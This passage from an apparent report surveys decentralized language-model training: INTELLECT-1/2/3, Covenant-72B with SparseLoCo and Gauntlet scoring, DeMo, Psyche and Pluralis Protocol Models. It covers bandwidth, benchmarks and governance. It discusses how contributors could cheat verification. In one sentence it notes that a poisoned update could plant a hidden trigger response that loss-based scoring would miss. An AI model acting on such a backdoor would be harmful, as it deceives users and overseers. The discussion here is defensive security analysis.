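The run started with four servers and grew to 14, though some left or failed along the way. Data parallelism suits such changes because all replicas do the same job, and their results can be averaged however many there are. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any server that sent no signal for six seconds. If a server failed during an exchange, the others retried the exchange without it.

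A new server had to copy the current model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect had planned to let the other servers keep training during the copy, with the new server joining at the next outer step and reporting a change of zero. This worked, but the new servers' training loss jumped briefly in their first steps. Since new servers arrived only every few days, the team chose to pause the others during the copy instead. When four of twelve servers disappeared at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

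### How much time the links cost

Computing 100 inner steps took 38 minutes wherever the servers were. The time for synchronizing depended on distance.

| Location of the servers | Median time to synchronize | Time not spent communicating |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

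At launch, Prime Intellect had expected exchanges to take less than a minute and utilization to be 98%. Worldwide exchanges also varied more, and some took twice as long as the median.

In a ring all-reduce, each server sends almost twice the size of the model, which here is about 19 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Sending that much in 469 seconds requires about 300 megabits per second, and sending it in 103 seconds requires about 1.4 gigabits per second. A home connection with 60 megabits per second would need about 40 minutes, which is longer than the computing takes.

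Since the slowest link holds up the whole ring, a program kept measuring the bandwidth between servers and ordered the servers to make the slowest link as fast as possible. The communication library required a virtual private network, and Jaghouar and colleagues found that sending all traffic through it slowed exchanges between continents. A library built for the open internet might therefore have done better than 83%.

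But these percentages cover only the time lost to communication. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the run had about 93,000 inner steps, or 930 rounds. Even if every round had taken the worldwide 46 minutes, the rounds would have filled only 30 of the run's 42 days. Pausing for newcomers, saving the model and returning to an earlier copy must explain part of the difference. Over the full 42 days, the run spent roughly 58% of its time computing.

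### What stayed central

The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) presents INTELLECT-1 as its example of community-driven training. The community supplied computing power, but Prime Intellect made nearly all the decisions. It wrote the software, chose the model's design and settings, and ran the main register of which servers were present. It also assembled the training data from five public datasets, with help from Elie Bakouch of Hugging Face. More than half of the data came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

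After pretraining, the company worked with Arcee AI to turn the model into an assistant. They trained many variants on example conversations and on preferences between answers, then merged the best ones. Part of this training used the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model that Meta alone had trained.

Investors funded Prime Intellect's own work. The company later raised another $15 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund, bringing its total to over $20 million. Its *INTELLECT-1 Release* lists new economic incentives for contributors as a next step. A later project, Covenant-72B, built its training run around payments to contributors.

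### Quality compared with centrally trained models

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with older open models of similar size. The table adds each model's training compute, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

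| Model | Compute (10²² FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 4.2 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4.2 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.3 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 did better than Falcon-7B on two of the three tests with about the same computation. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in early 2023, used 30% more computation and did better than INTELLECT-1 on all three. INTELLECT-1 probably benefited from better data, since it used FineWeb-Edu, which was not released until 2024. Its scores are respectable for a model trained this way, but Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that it lagged behind the leading models of the time, which were trained on about ten times as much text.

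The INTELLECT-1 Technical Report calls the results strong evidence that DiLoCo works at 10 billion parameters. The results cannot show how much DiLoCo lowered the model's quality, because nobody trained the same model on the same data with data parallelism. Google's experiments with models of this size used at most four replicas, while INTELLECT-1 averaged about ten, judging by the number of tokens per step.

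### INTELLECT-2: contributors generate the training data

For its next model, Prime Intellect moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They gave it 259,000 mathematics and 26,000 programming problems.

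One round works as follows:

1. A trusted training cluster publishes the latest version of the model through a network of relay servers.
2. Contributors' machines download it, generate 16 answers to each problem, and score them. A correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, with a deduction for missing a requested length. A program must pass all its tests to count as correct.
3. The machines upload their answers, and trusted validators check that they did the work properly.
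4. When 4,096 usable answers to 256 problems have come in, the training cluster updates the model in eight steps of 512 answers each.

The training method, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), adjusts the model according to how each answer's score compares with the scores of other answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version, each correct answer then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them. The system discards such groups and requests more from the contributors.

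The cluster and the contributors don't wait for each other. While the cluster trains on one batch of answers, contributors generate later batches with a version of the model that is about two rounds old. In the main run, distributing the model's 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average, and collecting and checking enough answers took another 29. The cluster needed 21 minutes for its part of a round, so it could complete about two rounds in those 43 minutes.

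### Why this phase tolerates slow links

Contributors do not need to communicate with each other to generate answers. Each one downloads a model and sends back text. A full batch of 4,096 answers, with 10,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, totals about 160 megabytes across all contributors. Pretraining a model of this size with DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers would require every replica to send about 60 gigabytes per round.

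Old answers also remain useful. A correct proof is still correct after the model has changed, even if the new version would have been slightly less likely to write it. Jaghouar and colleagues contrast this with delaying gradients, which interferes with the optimization itself. Their training program treats old answers as if the current model had written them. Before the main run, they tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and even with a delay of four rounds, its scores rose as quickly as with no delay.

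The tolerance for delay has limits. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a contributor would need 83 minutes to download the 62 gigabytes, and by then the cluster would be about four rounds ahead. Nobody in the project had tested longer delays.

Contributors also need less memory than in pretraining. They store only the model's parameters, at 2 bytes each, and some working data, while the training cluster needs about 16 bytes per parameter. Contributors can therefore take part with a single large data-center chip or several consumer graphics cards, and those with slow machines can contribute fewer answers.

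Contributors did most of the computation, which went into generating answers. Generation used about 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model, or around 80% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow. Harder problems yield fewer correct answers, so each useful answer takes more attempts, and with longer reasoning each attempt uses more computation.

The remaining fifth needs fast links, and here it stayed in one cluster. INTELLECT-2 therefore showed that a central site can be much smaller than the whole run, but not how to eliminate that site. The project also relied on Alibaba's earlier pretraining of QwQ-32B. Jaghouar and colleagues suggested that several clusters might each train a version of the model and combine the versions with DiLoCo, but left this for future work.

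### Checking the contributors' answers

Contributors could try to save money by running a smaller model or a lower-precision version of the correct one. To catch this, each machine uses a method called TOPLOC to record a compact fingerprint of the model's last internal activations every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between chips. Because the text already exists, the validator can process all tokens in parallel instead of one after another, which makes checking up to 100 times faster than generating. Recording the fingerprints slows contributors down by about 1%.

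A contributor could get around the fingerprint check by generating the answer with a small model and then running it once through the large model to produce valid fingerprints. The validators therefore also check the probability that the large model assigns to each token. Text from another model contains many tokens that the large model would rarely generate.

Other checks close off simpler tricks:

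- A formula based on the machine's address and the current round determines which problems it gets, so nobody can pick the easy ones.
- An answer must either reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%, so contributors cannot save work by cutting answers short.
- Reported scores must lie within the permitted range.

Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the system rejected the file, penalized the contributor and removed the machine from the run. The scores are the weakest point, because contributors' machines graded the answers and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe do not include grading them again.

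The checks depend on trusted machines. Prime Intellect ran the validators, the training cluster, the relay servers and the service that assigned tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues call the task service and the directory of machines potential single points of failure, and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system. They had decided against letting contributors pass the model to each other, because this would have revealed their internet addresses and exposed them to attacks.

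### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

The experiments lasted two weeks and cost about $100,000, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with Weisser. The resulting model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming and slightly worse at following instructions.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
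|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to the starting model, which had little left to learn from this kind of training. The model also did not learn to keep to a requested length. In their preliminary runs, models eventually collapsed, and limiting the size of updates only delayed the collapse. Instability increased with model size and was worse for QwQ-32B than for a similar model without earlier reinforcement learning, so slow links were probably not the main cause.

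### INTELLECT-3 and Prime Intellect in 2026

Prime Intellect trained its next model in one place (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It started from the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, an open mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token. Over two months, the company trained this model further on a cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips with links of 400 gigabits per second. For reinforcement learning, it used 16 servers to update the model and 44 to generate answers, a ratio similar to INTELLECT-2's.

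Senghaas and colleagues give no reason for using a single cluster. The time needed to send the model to remote contributors would probably not have ruled them out by itself. The model is 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and would take about 48 minutes to send at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved. A training step took 25 minutes, so the model would have arrived about two steps late, and the system accepted answers up to eight steps old. The software can also still generate answers on several clusters.

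But using one cluster had other advantages. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on example answers, with all 512 chips exchanging data at every step. During reinforcement learning, the fast network let servers switch to a new version of the model in the middle of an answer. Without this, each step took more than twice as long. The programming tasks also required thousands of isolated environments for running code, which are easier to manage in one place than on strangers' machines.

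By 2026 Prime Intellect was mainly selling computing power and training tools. In July, Silicon Valley Daily reported in *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) that the company had raised $130 million and had over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualized revenue. Palazzolo put its value at $1 billion in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* and called it a "neocloud", a term for newer companies that rent out AI chips. In August the company launched a coding agent. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) described in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* how more than 2,000 copies of AI agents rewrote that program in two weeks. Bishop (2026) reported in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle* that the company bought Moondream in October, largely for technology that makes models run faster.

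Prime Intellect's argument for opening up AI development had also changed. In 2024, it wanted to pool chips scattered around the world to pretrain models that could rival those of the big laboratories. In its 2026 funding announcement, it argued that reinforcement learning lets other companies build frontier AI by training models on their own products.

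## Covenant-72B: open participation and compressed updates

Prime Intellect chose who could contribute to INTELLECT-1. In March 2026 the AI lab Covenant AI published a model seven times as large that strangers had trained together. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with enough chips could join without approval and leave at any time. Participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work. Training a model of this size required much smaller updates than INTELLECT-1's 8-bit ones. The organizers also needed a way to tell whether a stranger's update was any good.

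### How SparseLoCo shrinks an update

Google's researchers had found that setting some of the numbers in an update to zero hurt Streaming DiLoCo. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, makes this work by remembering what it leaves out. Replicas train alone for H inner steps, as in DiLoCo. Each replica then prepares its message as follows:

1. It computes its change over the round.
2. It adds 95% of the remainder that it did not send in earlier rounds.
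3. It keeps only the largest entries, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero (sparsification).
4. It rounds each kept entry to one of four values, which takes 2 bits (quantization).
5. It sends the result and stores everything that sparsification and rounding removed as the new remainder (error feedback).

All replicas average the messages and subtract the average from the shared model. Here are two rounds for one replica with five parameters. It sends the two largest entries in each round, and the four permitted values are −0.42, −0.14, 0.14 and 0.42. The real method calculates these values from the entries it is about to send.

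| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in round 1 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| **Sent in round 1** | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Remainder | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95% of the remainder | 0.076 | −0.076 | 0.285 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Change in round 2 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Sum | 0.126 | −0.176 | 0.485 | 0.029 | −0.131 |
| **Sent in round 2** | 0 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
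| New remainder | 0.126 | −0.036 | 0.065 | 0.029 | −0.131 |

In round 2, the second parameter changed less than the fifth, but the replica sent the second because it had moved in the same direction in both rounds. Small changes that persist add up in the remainder until the replica sends them, while changes that keep reversing cancel out.

DiLoCo's outer momentum has a similar effect, and SparseLoCo drops it. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo works badly, probably because momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that were sent. When error feedback replaces momentum, sending less can give a better model. In a test with a 512-million-parameter model, eight replicas and H = 15, the loss was 2.70 when replicas sent 3% of the entries and 2.77 when they sent 25%. Sending more entries leaves a smaller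 remainder to act as momentum.

The last column of the next table, which is from the same test, shows the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges. DeMo, an earlier method from the company Nous Research, compresses updates but exchanges them at every step.

| Method | Entries sent | Loss | Data sent by each replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All | 2.69 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | All | 2.76 | 84 GB |
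| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 0.9 GB |

When replicas sent a random 3% of entries instead of the largest 3%, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding the entries to 2 bits did not raise the loss, but rounding them to 1 bit made training fail, with a loss of 4.79.

Covenant-72B used stronger compression than the best setting in this test. It divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each, or 1.56%. An entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. Compared with sending every entry in 32 bits, the saving is

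(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

This is the compression of more than 146-fold that Lidin and colleagues report. Compared with INTELLECT-1's 8-bit numbers, the factor is about 37.

The small experiments suggest that this setting raised the loss. With 16 replicas sending 1.56% of the entries, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 at H = 15, against 2.77 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data parallelism. At H = 50, its loss was 2.92, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87. Covenant-72B used H = 30 and about 17 replicas, which falls between these cases. The increase was probably smaller in a model this large, as it was for DiLoCo in Google's tests. In the largest controlled SparseLoCo test, with 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas sending 6.25% of the entries, the loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for data parallelism.

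### The run

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, this took

6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a thirteenth of what Meta spent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Each participant ran a full replica and needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, most of the memory on eight such chips. To make room, each replica moved the remainder to ordinary memory during training and moved Adam's averages there while it prepared its message. Participants needed no approval, but the hardware requirement excluded nearly everyone. *Agora* (2026) describes a later open run, Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters.

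In each round, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, and the system used an average of 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. If each participant had the minimum of eight chips, the average update to the model combined the work of about 135 chips. At least 70 registrations contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants because registrations can change hands, but the true number could be lower because one person can hold several registrations. Participants could remain anonymous, so the list of registrations does not show which countries hosted the machines.

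The TAO Daily, a news site for followers of the cryptocurrency involved, reported the launch in September 2025, six months before the technical report appeared. At the reported pace of about 21 minutes each, the run's 6,190 rounds would take only 91 days, so many rounds must have taken longer or the run must have paused. Halfway through, participation was lower than planned, and the organizers held the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps so that the run could reach its target number of tokens. Later the loss stopped improving, and they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

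### Was the connection really that slow?

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication and other overhead, so computing took up 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was 83% when its servers were on three continents.

Lidin and colleagues say that no participant needed more than 500 megabits per second to download or 110 to upload. These speeds do not fit the size of the updates. At 14 bits per entry sent, one update is about 2 gigabytes. A participant in a group of 20 must download the other 19 updates, or 38 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Computing would then fill at most two thirds of the time. Downloading 38 gigabytes in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues may have confused megabits with megabytes, which are eight times as large, in which case the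 run needed good data-center connections. Or participants may have downloaded much of the data while their chips were still computing.

Downloads also limit how many participants can join. INTELLECT-1's ring all-reduce avoided this problem because the machines add up the updates along the way. SparseLoCo's replicas send different entries, and in Covenant-72B every participant downloaded every selected update separately, so each participant's downloads grow as more join. With 20 participants, each downloads 38 gigabytes per round. A ring with 8-bit numbers would require about 138, but it would need less than Covenant-72B's method beyond roughly 73 participants. A server that adds up the updates before passing them on would solve the download problem, but everyone would then depend on that server. *SPICE* (2026) instead lets each replica exchange sparse updates with only some of the others.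 It found that, for the same traffic, sending fewer entries to more neighbors gave better models.

### Results against older models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Meta's Llama 2 70B and with K2, an open model from the research project LLM360. Both were trained in single clusters. The table adds training compute to their comparison, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which noun a pronoun refers to.

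| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 0.6 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 | 5.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

The models saw no worked examples before answering, which probably explains why INTELLECT-1 scores lower here than in its own report.

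Covenant-72B roughly matched K2 with slightly less computation. It came close to Llama 2 on two of the four tests with a little over half the computation. But both baselines are old, with Meta's Llama 2 dating from 2023 and K2 from 2024. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, judged that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

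The lead on MMLU also depends on the last 1.3% of the training text. Before this final phase, Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both baselines. The organizers then switched from ordinary web text to a mixture of instructions, synthetic text, code and mathematics, and the score rose to 67.1. Covenant AI later trained the model further on example conversations, outside the network. The resulting model followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2, but it scored 63.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0 for K2's chat version.

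Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipes explain most of the gaps in the table. This is plausible, but those differences may also explain Covenant-72B's good results. Its web text came from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection that did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2. Nobody trained the same model on the same text in one data center, so SparseLoCo's effect on model quality at 72 billion parameters remains unknown.

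### Scoring strangers' work

An open run that pays its participants gives them a reason to cheat. Someone could send random numbers, copy another participant's update, or register twice and submit the same work under both names. An attacker could also try to ruin the model. INTELLECT-2's validators could compare each answer with the model that was supposed to have written it. In pretraining, an exact check would mean repeating hours of computation. It would also prevent participants from improving on the standard recipe, which Covenant AI wanted to allow.

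Its solution, called Gauntlet, judges updates by their effect. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how a validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one participant's update, and measures again:

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

An update that lowers the loss gets a positive score. Scores fluctuate from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few participants each round. It therefore ranks the tested participants against one another and keeps a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.

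To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns every participant a different portion of text in each round. An honest update should improve the model more on its assigned text than on random text, while a copied update should improve it about equally on both. The validator keeps a running average of which way this comparison goes and multiplies the participant's rating by it. A persistent copier's average tends toward zero, and so does its total score.

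Checks that take less compute cover more participants. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and a few numbers from the participant's copy of the model must closely match those in the validator's copy. Each failure reduces the running average by a quarter, so four failures in a row cut it by more than two thirds.

Each participant is paid in proportion to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score in the group. If three participants are 1, 2 and 3 points above the lowest, they receive 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 of the reward. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten chips would combine them into one strong entry instead of registering ten weak ones. It also favors large contributors over small ones. The updates with the highest scores go into the model. In Covenant-72B, the system also rescaled every update relative to the median size,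 so that no single update could dominate the average.

Gauntlet first ran on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with each round using 15 updates. The model scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, the same as a comparison model trained with ordinary data parallelism. Nobody could measure how much text the participants used, so they may have processed more than the comparison model did.

These results show that a paid, open run can produce a working model, but they provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. The published simulations tested a participant who used twice as much text and one who had fallen three rounds behind, and Gauntlet recognized both. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may escape the scoring, and that a harmful update could enter the model before its sender's rating falls. The loss test would also miss an update that improved predictions on ordinary text while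 teaching the model a hidden response to some rare phrase, because a small sample of ordinary text would not reveal that response.

### Who controlled the run

Covenant AI's training platform, Templar, ran as Subnet 3 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues a cryptocurrency called TAO and divides its rewards among more than a hundred projects, or subnets. Each subnet pays participants in its own token. Gaspar explains in *State of Bittensor* that since November 2025 a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much TAO investors move into it. Investors' demand for tokens therefore funded the run, and the model did not have to earn anything.

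Scores from several validators determined the payments, but in Gauntlet's first version, only the validator with the largest token deposit chose which updates entered the model and supplied the saved copies that newcomers started from. Participants could come and go freely but had no say in what they were training. Covenant AI designed the model, selected the text and changed the learning rates during training. Every update passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, because this was simpler than connecting the participants directly and gave each file a reliable time stamp.

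Covenant AI itself had less control than it wanted, and it left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after publishing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively making decisions for the three people who formally controlled the network's upgrades. Dare also said that Steeves had stopped the payments to Covenant AI's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

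Steeves did not answer the accusations that evening. Gaspar later wrote that Steeves had dispelled many of them and believed Covenant AI wanted to use its success to raise money elsewhere. Gaspar owns a company that analyzes Bittensor's subnets and has declared an interest in the network's popularity. Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens as it left, and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. Participants who had kept their pay in these tokens lost money, though they had no part in the dispute.

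Four days later, Steeves had a new project running on Subnet 3, although Dare still held the subnet's owner key, according to The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. This somewhat supports Dare's view of who was in charge, though validators may have followed Steeves by choice. Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, said he had written Templar's original mechanism and that it was too limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware.

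The replacement, Teutonic, is a contest. Participants download the best model so far, train it further by any means they like, and submit the result. If a submission predicts a test sample clearly better than the current model, it replaces that model and its creator collects the rewards. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the public description of the first large result, reports 2,163 challenges between June and August 2026, of which 203 succeeded. The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1. *Teutonic-I 10B* does not identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions.

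Teutonic avoids the problem of slow links by giving up joint training. Each challenger trains alone, and the work behind nine out of ten challenges goes unused. The contest can find good training recipes, but every challenger still needs enough chips to train the whole model. That requirement would be much harder to meet for a trillion-parameter model, which is Steeves's stated goal.

Dare promised new projects outside Bittensor. Covenant AI's researchers published a revised SparseLoCo paper in July 2026, but the company has apparently not announced another large training run.

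### Nous Research's DeMo, Psyche and Consilience

Nous Research had pursued the same goal since 2024 with a different method. *DeMo* (2024) starts from the momentum that an optimizer builds up from past gradients. Each replica keeps its own momentum, sends a compressed version at every step, and subtracts what it sent, so the rest stays in the momentum as error feedback.

DeMo compresses the momentum with a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block of numbers as a sum of waves. Each replica sends only the strongest waves. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* reported that the waves' exact strengths hardly mattered, and that sending only their signs and positions made messages more than three times smaller. The SparseLoCo paper found the transform unnecessary for replicas that train alone for several steps. In its tests, adding it raised SparseLoCo's loss from 2.72 to 2.75.

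DeMo avoids long rounds of separate training, so the replicas never drift far apart. But they must exchange messages thousands of times, and the delays add up. In the comparison using a 512-million-parameter model, DeMo sent almost nine times as much data as the better version of SparseLoCo and had a higher loss, though SparseLoCo's own developers ran that comparison.

In 2024, Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model in a first public test. Its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* then described a plan to pretrain, adapt and serve its next generation of models on Psyche, a network that pools idle chips around the world. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps track of each run, and participants exchange updates directly. Psyche's first large model was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Contributors to Consilience needed approval, unlike contributors to Covenant-72B.

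Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It had used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven of their tests. On MMLU it scored 24.2, no better than guessing. An unfinished model can score poorly because its learning rate is still high, so this result does not settle whether DeMo works at that size.

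Nous Research did not take Consilience much further. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company said the run had shown that large models could be trained over the internet, and that it would now train several new models in parallel to improve quality. By October 2025 PsycheFoundation, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was publishing models with 4 billion parameters. Its last update to the Consilience version that Lidin and colleagues tested was in August. Lidin and colleagues still listed the run as ongoing in March 2026, but it had probably stopped by then.

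## Protocol Models: splitting the model itself among participants

Every participant in Covenant-72B needed eight data-center chips because each participant held the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica of a trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes, about fourteen times as much as a replica of Covenant-72B. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce the data that replicas exchange, but each replica still holds the whole model. Model parallelism gives each participant only part of the model, but the machines must then exchange data for every piece of text they process. In March 2025, Pluralis, a research lab that wants many participants to train and own models together, still called model parallelism over slow links an unsolved problem. It published its own method three months later.

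### SWARM's temporary pipelines

The method builds on pipeline parallelism, which splits the model by layers. An ordinary pipeline is a fixed chain, so one slow machine holds up the rest and one failure stops training. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, replaced the chain with routes that can change for every batch. Several machines hold the same stage, a block of consecutive layers, and training works as follows:

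1. A small program called a trainer looks up which machines currently serve the first stage.
2. It picks the machine with the least total processing time so far, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches.
3. The activations go to a machine in the next stage, which the trainer picks in the same way.
4. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer bans it for a while and sends the batch to another machine in that stage.
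5. After enough batches, the machines in each stage average their gradients and update their layers.

Training continues as long as every stage has at least one working machine, and machines can switch to a stage that has too few. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on low-power cloud chips, over links of less than 200 megabits per second. The model reused its layers, and would have had about 13 billion parameters without this sharing.

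### The square-cube law

Slow links matter less for wider models. A model's width is how many numbers its layers pass on for each token. Doubling the width doubles the data that a stage sends but quadruples the computation, because both dimensions of the layers' parameter matrices double. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. The name comes from a simplified case in which the batch grows with the width, so that a layer multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations but produces only n² numbers.

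The next table applies the law to a stage with four layers. The first row uses the width of Pluralis-8B, the lab's 2026 model. The calculation assumes passages of 4,096 tokens, 32 bits per number, 12 × width² parameters per layer, and a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second.

| Width | Data sent per passage | Time for the forward pass | Bandwidth needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
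| 5,120 | 671 megabits | 0.10 seconds | 6.5 gigabits per second |
| 10,240 | 1,342 megabits | 0.41 seconds | 3.3 gigabits per second |
| 20,480 | 2,684 megabits | 1.65 seconds | 1.6 gigabits per second |

Each doubling of the model's width halves the bandwidth that a stage needs. Data parallelism doesn't benefit in this way, because the gradient grows as fast as the computation. Faster chips and more stages both raise the bandwidth needed, because they shorten the computing time between transfers. Even the widest model in the table needs eight times the bandwidth of a 200-megabit connection.

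### Sending 40 numbers instead of 4,096

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the data sent between participants by a factor of up to 100. The usual ways of compressing gradients work badly on activations, because an error in one layer changes the input to every later layer. The paper proved that such errors can grow exponentially with depth. Training failed at 100-fold compression when participants sent only the largest numbers or a simplified version of the activations.

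Pluralis's own method, Protocol Models, restricts the model so that most of the data sent between machines becomes redundant. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum. The sum starts with the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The last matrices in each layer determine which directions its output can take. If all layers are limited to the same 40 directions, everything they add to the sum stays within those directions, however many layers there are. A machine can then send 40 coordinates per token instead of 4,096 numbers.

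The embeddings need more than 40 directions, and restricting them too made the model worse. So every machine keeps a fixed table of embeddings. The sender subtracts the embedding, and the receiver adds it back.

Here is an example with a width of four and a single shared direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5):

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Activation | (4, 3, 5, 2) |
| Fixed embedding | (1, 0, 2, −1) |
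| Difference | (3, 3, 3, 3) |
| **Number sent** | 6 |
| 6 × shared direction | (3, 3, 3, 3) |
| Embedding added back | (4, 3, 5, 2) |

The receiver recovers the activation exactly. The same compression can be applied to the gradients sent back, because the parts outside the shared directions would not affect the training of any earlier layer.

The transmission loses no information, but the restriction could still make the model worse. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm because these matrices also come to use only a few directions in ordinary training. In their test of a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the compressed version reached a perplexity of 12.53 on web text, against 12.61 for the ordinary one.

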